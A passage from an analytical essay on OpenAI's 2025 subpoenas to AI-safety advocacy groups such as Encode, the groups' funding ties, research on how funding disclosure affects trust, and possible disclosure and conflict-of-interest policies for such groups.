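Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests Encode received. Most mention Musk or his companies, but one was for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, and another was for all documents and communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Calvin said the SB 53 request covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

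Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 and only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

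This explanation covers only part of what OpenAI asked for. Michael Page, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned alongside several of the groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding and that three other subpoenaed nonprofits had filed no brief in the case. Musk's lawsuit also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed every message about a California bill. Kwon said that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate, but Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

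OpenAI seems to have learned very little. Encode objected and did not hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never answered the objection. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyer said that some of the documents did not exist and refused to supply others. The period for gathering evidence then ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

In late August, a magistrate judge also temporarily barred OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any part Meta played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The order did not decide whether the nonprofits had to comply.

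Calvin says that Musk has never funded Encode and that they have never spoken. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, and the institute has more recently funded Encode, which may be why OpenAI's requests name the institute. But a ten-year-old gift is poor evidence that Musk was behind a brief in 2025.

The subpoenas were still a burden for small organisations. Encode had three full-time employees, according to Calvin. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring. He said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news reports about its subpoena (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*).

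OpenAI still alleges on its website a smear campaign led by Musk and people acting for him. OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary says in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the company wants to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors".

Encode appears to have received money from an investor in one of OpenAI's competitors. The investor is Jaan Tallinn and the competitor is Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's subpoena to Encode mostly sought ties to Elon Musk. OpenAI could have learned about Tallinn's grants without a subpoena, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes them online.

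### Does knowing about the money change whom people trust?

Companies evidently think that visible ties make their defenders look less independent. *Hall of Mirrors* quotes a Monsanto executive who wanted to keep the company "in the background" while outside experts defended its weedkiller, to protect the experts' credibility.

Experiments in other fields suggest that he was right to worry. In 2012 a team led by Aaron Kesselheim asked American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the listed funder was a drug company as when it was the government's National Institutes of Health, even if the trials were equally rigorous. They probably trusted the rigorous company-funded trials too little.

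People can also react too little. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. The researchers suspected that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

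Neither experiment involved an AI group or a former official, and legislators are in a very different position from people looking at a jar of coins. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing legislative aides the same testimony on a frontier AI bill and varying what it says about the speaker: no background, a grant from an investor in Anthropic, or five years as a Senate aide. A past government job might well increase trust, particularly if the speaker had worked for the reader's own party.

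Research on Congress suggests why appearing independent is valuable. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study by Geoffrey Lorenz, which found that committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented many different interests, but not if it simply had more supporters. For an AI safety group, support from the Nebraska Catholic Conference may therefore be worth more than support from another AI safety group with the same donor.

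Readers have to make similar judgments about the coverage. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, discloses that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid for the reporting. When it mentions an advocacy group funded by Omidyar Network, it adds that the network also funds Tech Policy Press. More outlets could include this kind of disclosure, which takes only a short sentence.

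Transformer, which published Hashim's article, belongs to Tarbell, which has received money from Open Philanthropy. But Transformer has criticised both Anthropic's draft bill and the secrecy of the AI safety PACs. Mowshowitz, whose post is the fullest account of the subpoenas, helped evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, when it recommended a grant to Encode. On the other side, the Washington Examiner is conservative and Dossier is openly hostile to the groups. These ties and views probably affect which facts the writers look for, though they don't make those facts wrong.

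### What would help, and what it would cost

A public list of each group's donors, like the one the research group Epoch AI publishes, would do the most good. Corporate giving shows how little the public can see without such lists. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that politics may motivate 6.3 per cent of large companies' charitable giving, about two and a half times what the companies give through their political action committees. An article on the research from Chicago Booth, a business school, calls such grants "virtually undetectable" for people without access to detailed data.

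A list of donors would give the groups' opponents material to use against them and put off some donors. After the subpoenas, a donor could reasonably worry about being subpoenaed too. States can't easily require such lists, since the Supreme Court in 2021 struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the reports were meant to be confidential. The groups would therefore have to disclose their donors voluntarily, and many of their opponents would not do the same.

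A senator in the middle of a hearing also won't see a yearly list on a website. Witnesses could name their organisation's largest donors in their written testimony and say whether any of those donors has invested in an AI company. This would be easy, though somewhat embarrassing. The coin experiment is a reason not to expect too much from such disclosure.

Some conflict-of-interest policies would be easy for a group to adopt, while others could ruin it. A promise that donors never see or approve its positions before publication would be easy to make but hard for outsiders to check. The group could also bar its policy staff from owning shares in AI companies, but it would lose some recruits from industry. Refusing money from investors in AI companies would be much more convincing, but it would rule out Tallinn's two grants to Encode, which make up about 72 per cent of the money in Encode's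 grants of known size. The Secure AI Project would lose its only known grant.

Replacing that money with small donations would take years and a lot of staff time. An easier compromise would be to cap any one donor's share of the budget, perhaps at a third, and publish the figure each year.

The groups could also report more lobbying than the law requires. In California, a group could publish the names of employees who work on a bill but fall below the registration threshold, roughly how many hours they spent, and which amendments they proposed or opposed. For a staff of ten, this might take a day or two each quarter. Industry lobbyists would also learn what the group was working on, so it would make sense for most groups to publish after the session ends, as Nebraska does with lobbyists' positions.

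Former aides raise a different problem, which a group could address by setting its own cooling-off period. If Encode had applied New York's two-year rule to Seve Christian in Sacramento, it would have lost direct access to the office that wrote SB 53. Christian could still have drafted bills and advised colleagues, but Encode lists only one person in Sacramento, so it would have needed to hire someone else to talk to legislators.
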